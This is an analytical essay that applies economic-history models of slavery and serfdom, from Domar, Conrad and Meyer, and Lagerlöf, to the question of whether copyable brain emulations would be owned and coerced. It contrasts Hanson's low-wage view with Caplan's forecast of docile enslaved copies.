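# What the Economics of Slavery Suggests About the Exploitation of Copyable Minds

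## Copyable minds and the economics of slavery: the basic terms

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation of a good lawyer would be a good lawyer stored as a file, and whoever held the file could copy the lawyer almost for free. The copies could not run away, since they would exist only on hardware that somebody else controlled. Would anyone bother to own such workers and force them to work?

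Economic historians have spent some seventy years on the older version of that question, asking when forcing people to work was profitable for those who did it and what made it unprofitable. Forecasts about emulations rely on their answers but reach very different conclusions. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) describes an economy of emulated workers ("ems") and concludes that owning them would bring little profit, because their wages would barely exceed the cost of running them. In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that his fellow economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, expects all emulations to be docile slaves. A third view starts from *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, in which Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) argue that coercing human workers can enrich an employer while leaving employer and worker, taken together, worse off.

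### What an emulation is, and what an operator could do with one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal cause and effect, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that reproduces only the behavior is a simulation. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it. This difference matters to an employer because much of what makes a worker valuable is never written down.

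The saved state of a mind is a template, and each running instance is a copy. The operator is whoever controls the hardware. An operator with the template of a trained bookkeeper can start one copy or ten thousand, all with the same memories and habits at first, though they then diverge. Once one copy learns a job, every later copy made from it starts out knowing that job, so training costs very little per worker. The operator can also save a copy in the middle of a task (Hanson's ems can afford to do this every five minutes of experienced time) or pause it. A paused copy experiences nothing and costs only storage until someone restarts it.

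Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, over a range from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. A copy at a thousand times human speed would live through a year in under nine hours, at about a thousand times the hourly cost of a copy at human speed.

An operator can also delete a copy, or reset it to an earlier saved state, which erases whatever it has learned since, including any grudge or plan. In Hanson's scenario, most ems are short-lived copies that end after one brief task, and they think of that ending as something they choose not to remember rather than as death. This is a forecast about attitudes, and it matters a great deal, because a copy who saw the ending as death would be in an extremely bad position.

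Human emulation does not exist, and work on animal brains is still far from it. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small creatures such as worms and flies, with mouse and human work at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimeter, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its neurons. In September 2026 Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. After people had it "playing" video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly, because the map records how many connections join two neurons but not how strong or fast those connections are. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and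 three co-authors attached the wiring map of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body and trained a network in between until the fly walked realistically. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, estimates that human emulation is a few decades off.

### Slavery as a bundle of rights

Economists tend to divide ownership of a person into separate rights. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson distinguishes the rights to control a person's pain, actions and income, and calls someone a slave when another person owns all three rights. An owner can exercise these rights directly, return some to the slave, or sell them, and Hanson groups historical practice into four arrangements.

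Under *full control*, the worker decides and keeps almost nothing, and the owner uses pain or the threat of pain to force the worker into specific actions they hate. Galley rowing, silver mining and cotton picking are typical cases.

Under *mixed control*, workers have considerable discretion, are rarely punished, and can keep some income or status. Enslaved people more often worked on these terms if they were domestic servants, if their jobs required care or intelligence, or if their jobs gave them good chances of sabotage or escape. Some eventually bought their freedom.

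In the *debt* arrangement, the worker owes a payment but otherwise mostly chooses where to live and what to do. Many enslaved people in southern US cities lived roughly this way, paying their owners a fixed sum plus a share of their earnings.

*Ransom* means selling the rights back to the captive, or to the captive's friends and family. Corsairs captured Miguel de Cervantes, who later wrote *Don Quixote*, in 1575, and he spent five years captive in Algiers before his family and an order of friars paid his ransom.

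Free employees sell something like the mixed package every working day, and Hanson thinks the main difference is how easily they can change jobs. Hanson also thinks full control is the main reason to object to slavery, since the other packages look much closer to what people freely choose. That conclusion seems hasty, because an enslaved man in Charleston who paid his owner by the week could still lose his children to a sale whenever the owner needed cash, and no debtor's contract gives a creditor that power.

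All four arrangements could carry over to copies, though ransom would work differently. Cervantes's captor no longer had him after letting him go, but an operator who sells a copy its freedom may still hold the template and could immediately start another copy. Ransom would only work if the operator gave up every saved file, or if some authority could stop the operator from running them.

### What an owner pays for

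In 1957 the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer presented a paper, published the following year, that treated the purchase of an enslaved person as an investment like any other. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, a survey of the debate that followed, credits them with the first self-conscious use of economic theory and statistics on American history. The core of the method is a sum. An owner expects a worker to bring in some amount each year and to cost some amount each year, and the most that a sensible buyer will pay is the value today of all those yearly differences:

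P = (Y − C − S)/(1 + r) + (Y − C − S)/(1 + r)² + … + (Y − C − S)/(1 + r)^T

Y is the value of the worker's yearly output after the owner has paid for land, tools and materials. C is the running cost, which for a person means food, clothing and shelter, and for a copy means hardware and power. S is the cost of supervision, which includes watching, measuring, punishing and confining. T is the number of working years the owner expects. r is the interest rate, included because money that arrives later is worth less.

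If yearly output is 100, running cost is 40 and supervision cost is 20, the owner clears 40 a year. Over 20 years at a discount rate of 8 percent, the first 40 is worth about 37 today, the last is worth less than 9, and all 20 add up to a price of about 393.

If the working life is seven years instead of 20, the price drops to 208. If it stays at 20 years but the interest rate rises to 20 percent, the price drops to 195. If supervision costs 60 instead of 20, the price is zero. According to MeasuringWorth, a site on historical prices, old and infirm enslaved people in the American South could even have "negative" prices, because an owner might have to spend more on keeping them than they could produce. The operator of a copy never has to pay for this upkeep, because deleting the copy costs nothing.

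Conrad and Meyer took slave prices as given and solved for the rate of return. For women, they counted the value of the children as well as the cotton, because the law gave the owner both. According to Sutch, they estimated typical returns of 4.5 to 6.5 percent for men, rising to over 10 percent on the best Mississippi land, and returns of 7 to 8 percent for women. Other investments paid 6 to 8 percent or less. Later work mostly confirmed these estimates, and Sutch's best guess for the South as a whole is 6 to 8 percent.

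A normal return on owning slaves suggests that the market in human beings was working as a market, but it is very weak evidence that slavery would have lasted. If cotton had become less profitable, slave prices would have fallen until the return was normal again. That adjustment could continue only until the price reached zero, a limit that matters for the argument about copies.

The 40 a year is the ownership surplus, which is the free wage minus running cost and supervision cost, adjusted for any difference in output. Owners also rented enslaved people out, and Caplan's lecture notes on Econlib (2012) describe rental rates as comparable to the day wages of free laborers, since slaves could be made to work harder but needed more watching. An owner could thus collect roughly a free worker's pay while providing only subsistence. *A Classical-Marxian Model of Antebellum Slavery* (Clegg and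 Foley, 2019) gives nearly the same account using Marx's economics. It defines a slave's price as the present value of the extra surplus that owners could extract from people who, unlike wage workers, had no freedom to move to another employer or trade.

When workers can be copied, the price of any single worker should fall toward the cost of copying a file. Any remaining value would lie in the template and the legal right to run it.

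### Private profit and social gain

If the worker in this example would have earned the full 100 when free and spent 40 on living, enslavement costs that worker 60 a year. The owner gains 40 of this, and the other 20 is spent on overseers, locks and patrols, which produce nothing except obedience. The owner therefore earns a decent return, but the two together are 20 a year poorer, not counting the harm done by whippings.

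Even if force makes people work harder, the owner and worker together are still worse off. Suppose it raises output to 130 and the owner's gain to 70, so the economy produces more than it did. A free worker with pay tied to output could have earned the additional 30 but chose not to, so the worker's loss from exhaustion and lost time must exceed 30. Including that loss, the pair are still more than 20 worse off.

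Acemoglu and Wolitzky get the same result in a formal model. An employer spends money on "guns" (guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and the like) to make refusing the job worse for the worker. Coercion in the model always increases effort and always reduces total welfare, because it is a costly way of moving well-being from workers to employers. The result depends on the model's assumptions. In an earlier model by Michael Chwe, the employer can punish a worker but cannot worsen the worker's alternative to the job, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that coercion typically raises efficiency there. They rightly object that coercion consists mostly of making that alternative worse.

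On Overcoming Bias, Hanson is more open to the idea that slavery was efficient. Owners often kept people enslaved when they could have converted them into debtors or accepted a ransom, and Hanson infers that slavery was sometimes "locally efficient", leaving aside wider social harms. This is puzzling because, in the example above, a freed worker with 60 a year to spare could promise payments worth 589 today, while the owner values keeping the worker at only 393, so both should want the deal. Hanson suggests that lenders may have been unwilling to finance it or, more plausibly in his view, that full control got unusually high output on plantations. Southern legislatures also made it legally harder for owners to free people, for reasons unrelated to efficiency. In *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*, the economist John Moes had already disputed Conrad and Meyer's claim that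 economic forces often help to keep a slave system going.

A finding that slavery was profitable does not justify it. If anything, the claim that it was unprofitable has been used to excuse it. In 1905 the historian Ulrich Phillips, whom Sutch calls a racist and an apologist for slavery, argued that slaveholding had become unprofitable and that planters continued it for the sake of racial peace. Charles Ramsdell later added that slavery would have died out by itself within a generation, making the Civil War a needless tragedy. Conrad and Meyer's calculations that slavery was profitable helped to undermine that excuse.

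### The conditions that mattered

The terms of the price formula help explain why slavery was common in some places and absent in others. High free wages raise what an owner stands to gain, which is the basis of the economist Evsey Domar's hypothesis that slavery and serfdom appear where labor is scarce. A worker with good chances of leaving is expensive to hold because the owner must pay for patrols or concede better terms. Work that is easy to measure, such as cotton picked by the pound, is cheap to supervise, and the economist Yoram Barzel based his comparison of slave and free labor on the cost of monitoring.

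The cost of replacing enslaved workers determined how long owners tried to keep them alive. According to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, interest rates through most of history were too high for owners to profit from raising enslaved children, so enslaved populations dwindled until the next war refilled them, and owners often worked people to death. War was the main source of enslaved people, and much of the rest came from unpaid debts and from hungry families who sold themselves or their children. The American South was unusual in that its enslaved population grew by births.

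Copyable minds differ most from historical slaves in how they can be supplied. Rome needed armies to supply its slave markets. If the law allowed it, copies of a single productive enslaved em could fill an entire slave sector. Capture and breeding would no longer matter, and the number of unfree workers would depend almost entirely on whether anyone gained by using them.

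## The view that owning copies would be pointless

The argument that nobody would gain much by owning copies starts with the history of Russian serfdom. Until about 1550, Russian peasants could leave one landlord for another, but a century later they were serfs and no longer could. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, asked why they lost that freedom just as Russia was conquering huge stretches of empty farmland, which should have strengthened their bargaining position.

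Domar took the facts from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. From the later 1400s Moscow fought one war after another and could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates and expected them to live off the peasants who worked there. The peasants kept leaving, some for the newly conquered lands in the east and southeast and others for great landowners who offered better terms. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government restricted the peasants' right to move and finally abolished it.

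### Free land, free peasants and idle landowners

Suppose good land is free for anyone to take and farming requires only land and labor. A family on its own farm grows, say, 100 sacks of grain a year. Anyone who wants to hire that family must offer it at least 100 sacks. The family will grow only 100 sacks for an employer too, so the employer ends up with nothing, and nobody can live by owning land.

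Land varies in fertility, and farmers need seed, animals and tools. The owner of an unusually fertile estate can pay hired hands what they could earn elsewhere and still have something left. But if a good worker can save enough within a few years to start a farm, most farms will belong to the families who work them, as they did in the American North.

Suppose the government gives all the land to a small class of owners. Each family has to work for one of these owners but can choose which. Because there is so much land, each new family adds almost 100 sacks to whichever estate it joins. An owner who pays 60 will lose families to a neighbor who pays 80, who will lose them to someone who pays 95. The owners hold all the land but make very little from it, and the Russian soldiers were in the same position.

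Finally, the government forbids the families to leave. The bidding stops, and if a family can survive on 50 sacks, its owner can take the other 50. Domar points out that Russian serfs survived, and even multiplied, while working for themselves half the time or less, so they must have produced a large surplus that their owners could take.

Domar concluded that of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously." Which two a country ends up with depends on its government. The American North and Russia both had empty land, but farmers were free in the North and serfs in Russia. Domar could not explain why governments choose as they do, and admitted that this seriously weakened the model. He still expected slavery and serfdom to be more common where land was plentiful, and other economists have since tested this.

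### When an owner would let people go

Domar also asked when an owner would free people voluntarily. Let Pf be what a free worker produces in a year and Ps what an enslaved one produces. Wf is the free wage, and Ws is the cost of an enslaved worker's keep, in which Domar includes supervision. If either kind of worker could do the job, the owner will free people only if

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

An owner's enslaved workers might each produce 110 a year and cost 60, while free workers would each produce 130 and earn 100. Freeing a worker would raise output by 20 but raise the owner's labor bill by 40, so the owner would refuse even though the country would produce more. The 20 that the owner would lose is the ownership surplus, and Domar's condition holds only when that surplus is negative.

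Domar saw no guarantee that free labor would eventually win out over slavery. Many people had assumed it would because free workers are better motivated, an advantage they expected to matter more as technology advanced. Better technology raises what free workers produce, but it also tends to raise their wages, while the cost of an enslaved worker's keep can stay the same. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, made slavery far more profitable.

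Domar thought population growth without technical progress was a surer way out of slavery. As more people work the same land, each additional worker adds less to the harvest, and wages fall toward the cost of staying alive. Economists call this condition Malthusian. Hiring a free worker then costs hardly more than keeping a slave, and the free worker is less trouble to manage. Owning people becomes pointless and, in Domar's words, "they become free provided they stay poor." Their former owners lose nothing, because land is now scarce and the owners can live on its rents.

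In a footnote, Domar allowed that slavery might persist even then, for prestige or because slaves were more reliable than hired workers. But hiring lets an employer choose the best of several applicants.

### Why slavery paid best at middling population density

Domar's account doesn't explain why hunter-gatherers, who had plenty of empty land, rarely kept slaves, and it takes population as given. Lagerlöf (2006), in *Slavery and other property rights*, built a model to fill both gaps. In his model, the people who run a society can share output equally with everyone else, own the land and hire free labor, or own both the land and the workers. Enslaved workers receive only subsistence, but they need guards, who have to eat and grow no food.

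In the model, output is A^α × L^(1−α). A is the amount of land multiplied by its productivity, L is the number of people working it, and α is the share that goes to landowners when labor is free. With a population of P, a subsistence ration of c and γ guards for each enslaved worker, the payoffs to those in charge are:

- equal sharing: (A/P)^α
- free labor: α × A^α × P^(1−α), so long as the wage is above subsistence
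- slavery: A^α × (P/(1+γ))^(1−α) − cP

This example uses A = 100, α = 1/2, c = 1, and one guard for every four enslaved workers. Population is in arbitrary units.

| Population | Equal sharing | Free labor | Slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 15 | 17.8 |
| 25 | 2 | 25 | 20 |

When people are few, taking some of them out of the fields to stand guard is very wasteful. At a population of 9, a free worker would earn 1.67 and an enslaved one eats only 1, so an owner gains more from enslaving workers than he loses by using guards. At 25, the free wage has fallen to 1, so guarding workers only loses output. Lagerlöf designed the model to match a pattern in anthropological data that *The Roads To and From Serfdom* (Lagerlöf 2002) also describes. Slavery was most common in societies that farmed with metal tools but without plows, and less common among hunter-gatherers and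 plow farmers.

In Lagerlöf's model, slavery becomes more profitable than free labor again if technology improves faster than population grows. With a population of 25, raising A from 100 to 400 gives owners 64 from slavery and 50 from free labor. An industrial revolution should therefore have brought slavery back, and Lagerlöf avoids this prediction only by adding the assumption that guarding gets more expensive as work becomes more varied. If copies were cheap to guard, whether owning them was more profitable than hiring them would depend on whether their numbers kept up with technology.

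### From peasants to copies

Human populations fill empty land slowly because people can only have so many children. According to Domar's notes, those who raised enslaved children for sale gained from this delay. An operator, however, could start new copies of a mind as fast as factories could build hardware.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who exists as an emulation, or "upload". Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She is indifferent to having more copies of herself, so she agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends partly on what it can earn. If wages are well above her minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware. Even a few lawyers who reason like this, as long as there are too many of them to conspire, will keep copying themselves until contract lawyers earn only the lowest wage that any one of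 them will accept. Most other contract lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of the same woman.

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said the resulting wage would equal the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems competing for the job. If a million copies share a training cost of a million dollars, training adds a dollar to each copy's wage. A passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib reprinted extends this to talent. Since the most able workers can be as plentiful as any others, the wage premium for being clever or healthy mostly disappears, and employers hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

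From there the argument is Domar's: historically, Hanson told io9, it was high wages that attracted slavers.

All this assumes that enough ems will agree to be copied and that they have not organized to keep wages up. The reviewer Neerav Kingsland suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, that wages would still fall very low even if ems copied freely only as often as teenagers become pregnant. This seems right, because a single willing lawyer can supply as many copies as the market will take. An organized limit on copying is a more serious obstacle, since it would have to bind only the few people whose templates were worth running.

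Another reviewer, Peter McCluskey, asked whether wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and Hanson guessed 10 percent. On his blog, Hanson wrote that he expects a small gap because productivity would vary less among ems. In the United States, productivity at the 90th percentile is now about twice what it is at the 10th, and among ems he expects the ratio to be more like 1.1 or 1.2. That might leave a typical em two extra hours a day to spend as it liked.

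### Complex jobs, debt and slowing down

Hanson has other reasons for doubting that most ems would be slaves. Their jobs would mostly be complex, and he thinks the full control used on galleys and in cotton fields works badly for complex jobs. An investor who wants a share of an em's income can lend it money, since owning the em would add little and would damage its motivation. And unlike the hungry families who sold themselves into slavery, an em short of money can run at half speed for about half the cost and stay free.

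Hanson accepts that full control would probably be more efficient in some parts of such a large economy. On Overcoming Bias, he lists factors that discourage slavery today, including moral censure, stronger states, better credit markets and more complex work. He can think of only two trends that favor it, easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape. Those two would be overwhelming for copies, because an operator could in principle record everything a copy does, and the copy has nowhere to go. Caplan replies in his newsletter, Bet On It, that an employer who had tested a few dozen copies would know what to demand of all the others.

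The point about debt raises the old puzzle of why southern planters seldom turned enslaved people into debtors. Hanson suggested that credit markets had failed, but the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped planters buy slaves. Even so, a lender who would accept an enslaved person as collateral might still have refused to lend to that same person once free. Copies may find it easier to borrow, because Hanson expects lenders to treat all the copies of one person as a family and to refuse the family new loans if any copy defaults on purpose.

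Some of the history Hanson relies on is wrong. He writes that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, "about 10%" in the Roman Empire and the US South. Hansen corrects the figure for the South, where the share ranged from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to as much as 57 percent in South Carolina. Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* gives shares from the 1860 census of 47 percent in the Lower South, 29 percent in the Upper South and 13 percent in the border states. These are shares of the whole population, including owners and their children, so enslaved people probably did most of the work in the Lower South. Slavery could therefore become the usual way of getting work done when the surplus was large enough, and the claim that it would be rare among copies depends entirely on the surplus being small.

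### Minimum wages and hidden copies

In Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson warns that laws meant to protect copies from poverty could make the surplus large again. He begins with a passage in which the economist Paul Krugman restates Domar's argument about Russia and adds that serfdom had already withered in crowded Europe by 1300 "from lack of interest". That date looks too early, because historians whom Lagerlöf cites put serfdom's advanced decay in Western Europe at the end of the fifteenth century.

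A minimum wage or a limit on copying would hold the price of free labor above the cost of keeping a worker, as empty land did in Russia. Hanson imagines ems that cost $10 a year to create while the market wage is $100. Many people would then be tempted to copy ems against their will onto secret computers and torture them into working. To be sure of catching this, the authorities would have to keep inspecting every object that might house a computer. Hanson would rather let wages fall to near subsistence, which would mostly remove the temptation.

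How tempting it is to own copies depends on the wage free copies would earn. Suppose a copy costs $10 a year to run, forced and free copies produce the same amount, and supervision costs $1 a year per copy. If supervisors are also copies, that pays for one supervisor for every ten workers.

| Free wage | Running cost | Supervision cost | Ownership surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $1 | $89 |
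| $20 | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| $11 | $10 | $1 | $0 |
| $10.10 | $10 | $1 | −$0.90 |

At a wage of $11, which matches Hanson's guess of 10 percent above subsistence, the surplus from owning copies is already gone. At $10.10, an owner who keeps the whole margin above subsistence loses 90 cents a year on every copy. Owning copies could be profitable at that wage only if force made them produce about 9 percent more than free copies. The dispute with Caplan is therefore much more about output than about wages.

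Hanson's warning conflates the temptation to evade a minimum wage with the temptation to enslave. An employer who wants to dodge a $100 minimum wage need not kidnap anyone, because plenty of copies would presumably accept $11 in secret. Hanson told io9 that business people would evade such laws with hidden copies of themselves. Enslaving a captive instead of secretly hiring a volunteer at $11 saves at most a dollar, before the cost of supervision. The captive's main advantage to a criminal is that a volunteer can quit and report the operation. A minimum wage would certainly encourage hidden copying, but much of it might be consensual.

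Stealing copies can be profitable even when wages are low, because the free wage includes a share of the training cost that the thief does not pay. That share is tiny for a skill that a million copies use. But if $100,000 of training for a rare specialty is spread over a thousand copies, the share is $100 per copy, ten times the running cost in Hanson's example. Low wages would not prevent the outcome Hanson worried about in 1994, that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies, tortured into working in hidden corners.

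### A tiny margin and billions of copies

An owner who collected ten cents a year from each of ten billion copies would take in $1 billion a year. Costs also grow with the number of copies, so if supervising each one cost $1 a year, the owner would spend $10 billion to collect that $1 billion.

This calculation depends on supervision growing in step with the number of workers, as it does in Lagerlöf's model, where every enslaved worker needs a fraction of a guard. Supervision might not grow this way for copies. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests that someone could raise one em in a brutally punishing environment and then copy it, spreading the cost of breaking its will over all the copies. If this cost $100 million, it would come to a cent per copy, and the owner would keep $900 million of the billion. Planters could not do this, because each newly enslaved person had to be terrorized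 separately.

The $900 million would still be less than 1 percent of the $100 billion that the hardware costs to run. That would be a poor reward for risking prison if slavery were illegal. But firms routinely work hard to save 1 percent when the law allows it, and a company that saved nearly a billion dollars could pay for a lot of lobbying to keep slavery legal. The low-wage argument therefore gives much stronger reason to think slavery would not arise illegally than to think nobody would want it legalized.

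### The early years, when the surplus is largest

Wages reach the level Hanson describes only at the end of the process. When the first copies start work, there are few of them, and human wages still set the price of labor. Suppose a human accountant earns $80,000 a year and a copy of one costs $10,000 a year to run. Even after spending $5,000 on supervision, an operator who owned the copy would gain $65,000 a year. The situation resembles Domar's Russia, where new land was plentiful and workers were scarce.

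Hanson's scenario assumes that human-level AI has not arrived first. He told io9 that, at the rate of progress at the time, machines would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas. AI has since advanced far faster. If cheap AI systems already did accounting when the first copies appeared, the price of an accountant's work might be much lower, and so might the surplus.

Hanson responds to the danger of the early period by arguing that the first people scanned would have bargaining power. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he stresses that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either people volunteer because they expect decent treatment or someone has to kill people who refuse. He expects the first people scanned to be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery.

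That protects the volunteer on the day of signing but does much less once the file exists. A company can go bankrupt and sell its assets, or a legislature can change the law, and Hanson admits he cannot offer much assurance that attitudes will not change. Some of the people scanned early would also be unable to bargain. In 1994 Hanson suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival), if permission to experiment on their brains were easier to get. More recently he has predicted that destructive scans of the most promising young children would follow soon after those of the first adults.

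The early years might be short, but a fast copy could experience them as centuries. Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Domar criticized an earlier scholar, Herman Nieboer, for ignoring the possibility that serfdom, once established, might survive long after free land had run out. If owners of the first copies secured legal title while the surplus was $65,000 a copy, they might keep that title even after falling wages removed the reason for it.

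### Who collects the rents

Owning people becomes pointless in Domar's crowded society because landowners can get the same income from free workers. In the numerical example above, a population of 25 produces 50 in total. The landowners keep 25, and the workers share the other 25, which is exactly what they need to stay alive. An owner who enslaved them would still have to give them 25 to keep them alive, so slavery would not increase the landowners' income.

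Hanson expects ordinary humans to own most of the em world, at least for a while. Caplan summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots," after Julian Simon, an economist who expected population growth to bring plenty. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* restated it as plenty for capital and subsistence for labor, and pointed out that this was Karl Marx's forecast. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi describes a future with a similar division of property, in which people own land, data companies and computing companies but no AIs.

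Hardware owners seem to be in the same position as Domar's landlords, but hardware, unlike land, can be manufactured. If manufacturers respond to high rents by building more machines, the rent on a machine falls to the cost of producing it. The lasting income should go to owners of things that are hard to make more of, such as building sites, energy supplies and some patents.

Templates, the minds from which copies are made, might be another source of rent. In 1994 Hanson thought that if scanning a brain were expensive compared with copying an upload, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. A family of copies could also charge more than its running cost to recover what it had spent on training. To keep its price above running cost, the family might have to centralize decisions about copying, so that individual copies could no longer choose to copy themselves.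 Template rents would then exist only because copies had given up one of the rights that distinguish a free worker from an owned one.

### Being poor and being owned

Free copies may seem to have little to lose by being owned if they end up with bare subsistence anyway. Participants in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued about this. One of them, evidently Hanson, wrote that "having a low wage is just not like being a slave." He argued that most people in history were poor but did not live as slaves did, and that poor ems would have no hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them. Another participant replied that the poor must often do work they hate to survive, and that in many societies slaves had better housing than the poor.

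Comfort seems the wrong basis for comparing free and owned copies, because a free copy on a subsistence wage can still refuse to be copied, choose among employers, or turn down a job that involves torture. How useful these rights are depends on whether the copy can afford to use them, and so on McCluskey's question of how far its wage exceeds its running cost. A copy that costs $10 to run must work for ten years to save enough for one year off if its wage is $11, and for a hundred years if its wage is $10.10.

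A margin of ten cents a year, hardly worth an operator's trouble to take, could be enough for a free copy to retire permanently by slowing down. At a thousandth of human speed, a copy would cost about a cent a year to run. At 5 percent interest, 20 cents of savings would pay for that indefinitely, and a free copy earning $10.10 a year could save 20 cents in two years. It would then experience one day roughly every three calendar years, but it would never have to work again. Hanson mentioned this kind of retirement to io9 and said that the main threats to it were low interest rates and upheavals such as wars or revolutions.

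## The view that owners would coerce copies because they could

A free copy can retire on 20 cents of savings only if the people who run it let it have savings. Caplan thinks they mostly would not. In July 2016, after Hanson had complained of getting no argument out of him, Caplan set out five steps from cheap copying to slavery. He also toned down the position Hanson had pinned on him, that every em would be fully a slave with no human personality. Caplan's own version was that a large majority would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality." In paraphrase, the steps are:

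1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not either.
2. At the start, humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide those choices, and slavery would be an option.
3. Ignorance of what a worker can do is the only selfish reason not to treat that worker as a slave, especially when the owner can pick docile workers in advance.
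4. Copying removes the ignorance, because an owner can test some copies and hold the rest to the result.
5. Human control would last. Kinder treatment would cost more as copies multiplied, and copies chosen for docility would not organize a revolt.

The claims about ignorance and testing are economic, and they could be true even if people cared deeply about copies. The claim that people would not see copies as human is about sympathy and the law that Caplan expects to follow from it. The claims about who controls copies, at the start and later, combine economics with sympathy and law. Docility lowers an owner's costs, but an owner can select for it only if law and morals allow it, and economics cannot settle whether they would.

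Caplan does not mean his forecast as a warning, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. If they are not, he thinks the outcome is wonderful, since humans are rich and safe and the copies feel no pain. A commenter on the post found it odd to threaten something with torture if it feels nothing. Caplan could answer that a faithful emulation would react to a threat as its original would, whether or not it was conscious. His forecast would therefore still hold if emulations were conscious, but it would then be a forecast of slavery, with more slaves than any past society could have fed.

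### Would people feel for copies?

Caplan expects little sympathy because, he argues, empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, so people feel a great deal for other people and only a little for other mammals. He also thinks sympathy explains much of the present world's gentleness. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tried to restate Caplan's outlook as a list of claims. Caplan graded them in *Robin's Turing Test*, agreeing that without sympathy the victors in a war would enslave an utterly defeated enemy. He wrote that Americans would not enslave Canada even if it were profitable.

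He expects people to treat copies worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters. As evidence, he cites *The Twilight Zone*, where people's attitudes toward a human-looking character flip as soon as they learn it is a machine inside.

Survey evidence counts fairly directly against Caplan's video game comparison. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 US adults about sentient AI in 2021 and 2023. Of the kinds of AI they asked about, exact digital copies of human brains drew the most moral concern, with an average rating of 3.43, and AI video game characters drew the least, at 2.46. But people can express concern in a survey without giving anything up. Plenty of people who disapprove of cruelty to pigs still buy bacon, so farm animals, which Caplan also mentions, are probably the better guide to how people treat creatures whose misery makes something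 cheaper.

Some lawmakers have moved in the direction Caplan predicted. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine US state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted theirs, and Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's pending *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include any software capable of "simulating humanlike cognitive functions".

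An emulation of a human would seem to qualify as an AI system under the bill. Its lawyer might argue that an emulation reproduces thinking instead of simulating it, but the bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient, which would make the case hard to win. Legislators presumably had chatbots in mind and could amend such laws. Until they did, the law in these states would favor the operator of a human emulation by default.

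Hanson's main answer is that the first people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, is more concerned with power than with feelings. A copy needs hardware to live, can get it only from its operator, and has no recourse if the operator withholds it. It has an adult's mind but is about as vulnerable as a small child, possibly for its whole existence.

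Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man named Balthasar a child, along with a device that can rewrite the child's personality or kill it by remote control. Accepting is fine in a world where everyone always acts justly and clearly wrong in a world of sadists. For people in between, whether accepting is wrong depends on the rules that constrain people like Balthasar. Chomanski would prefer these constraints to come from several competing institutions rather than one central authority. If this is right, the sympathy Caplan describes matters mostly through its effect on the institutions people build, and a society could protect copies well even if the average person felt little for them.

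The feelings of managers may also matter more than those of owners. If copies ran a thousand times faster than people, a human owner who checked on them once a day would see them about once every three years of their time, so other copies would have to supervise them. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, expected these managers to sympathize with their staff for the same reasons human managers do. But Caplan notes that slaveholders picked field overseers for their lack of sympathy, and an operator who found one callous overseer could copy that overseer for every team.

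### Fear as a motive

According to Caplan, an owner without scruples holds back from terror only because he doesn't know what each worker can do. He must guess at a quota, and if he guesses too high, he punishes people who were already doing their best. For example, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. Caplan thinks this ignorance explains why owners rewarded enslaved artisans and city workers and let some of them buy their freedom. An owner of copies could remove most of the guesswork by testing a few of them.

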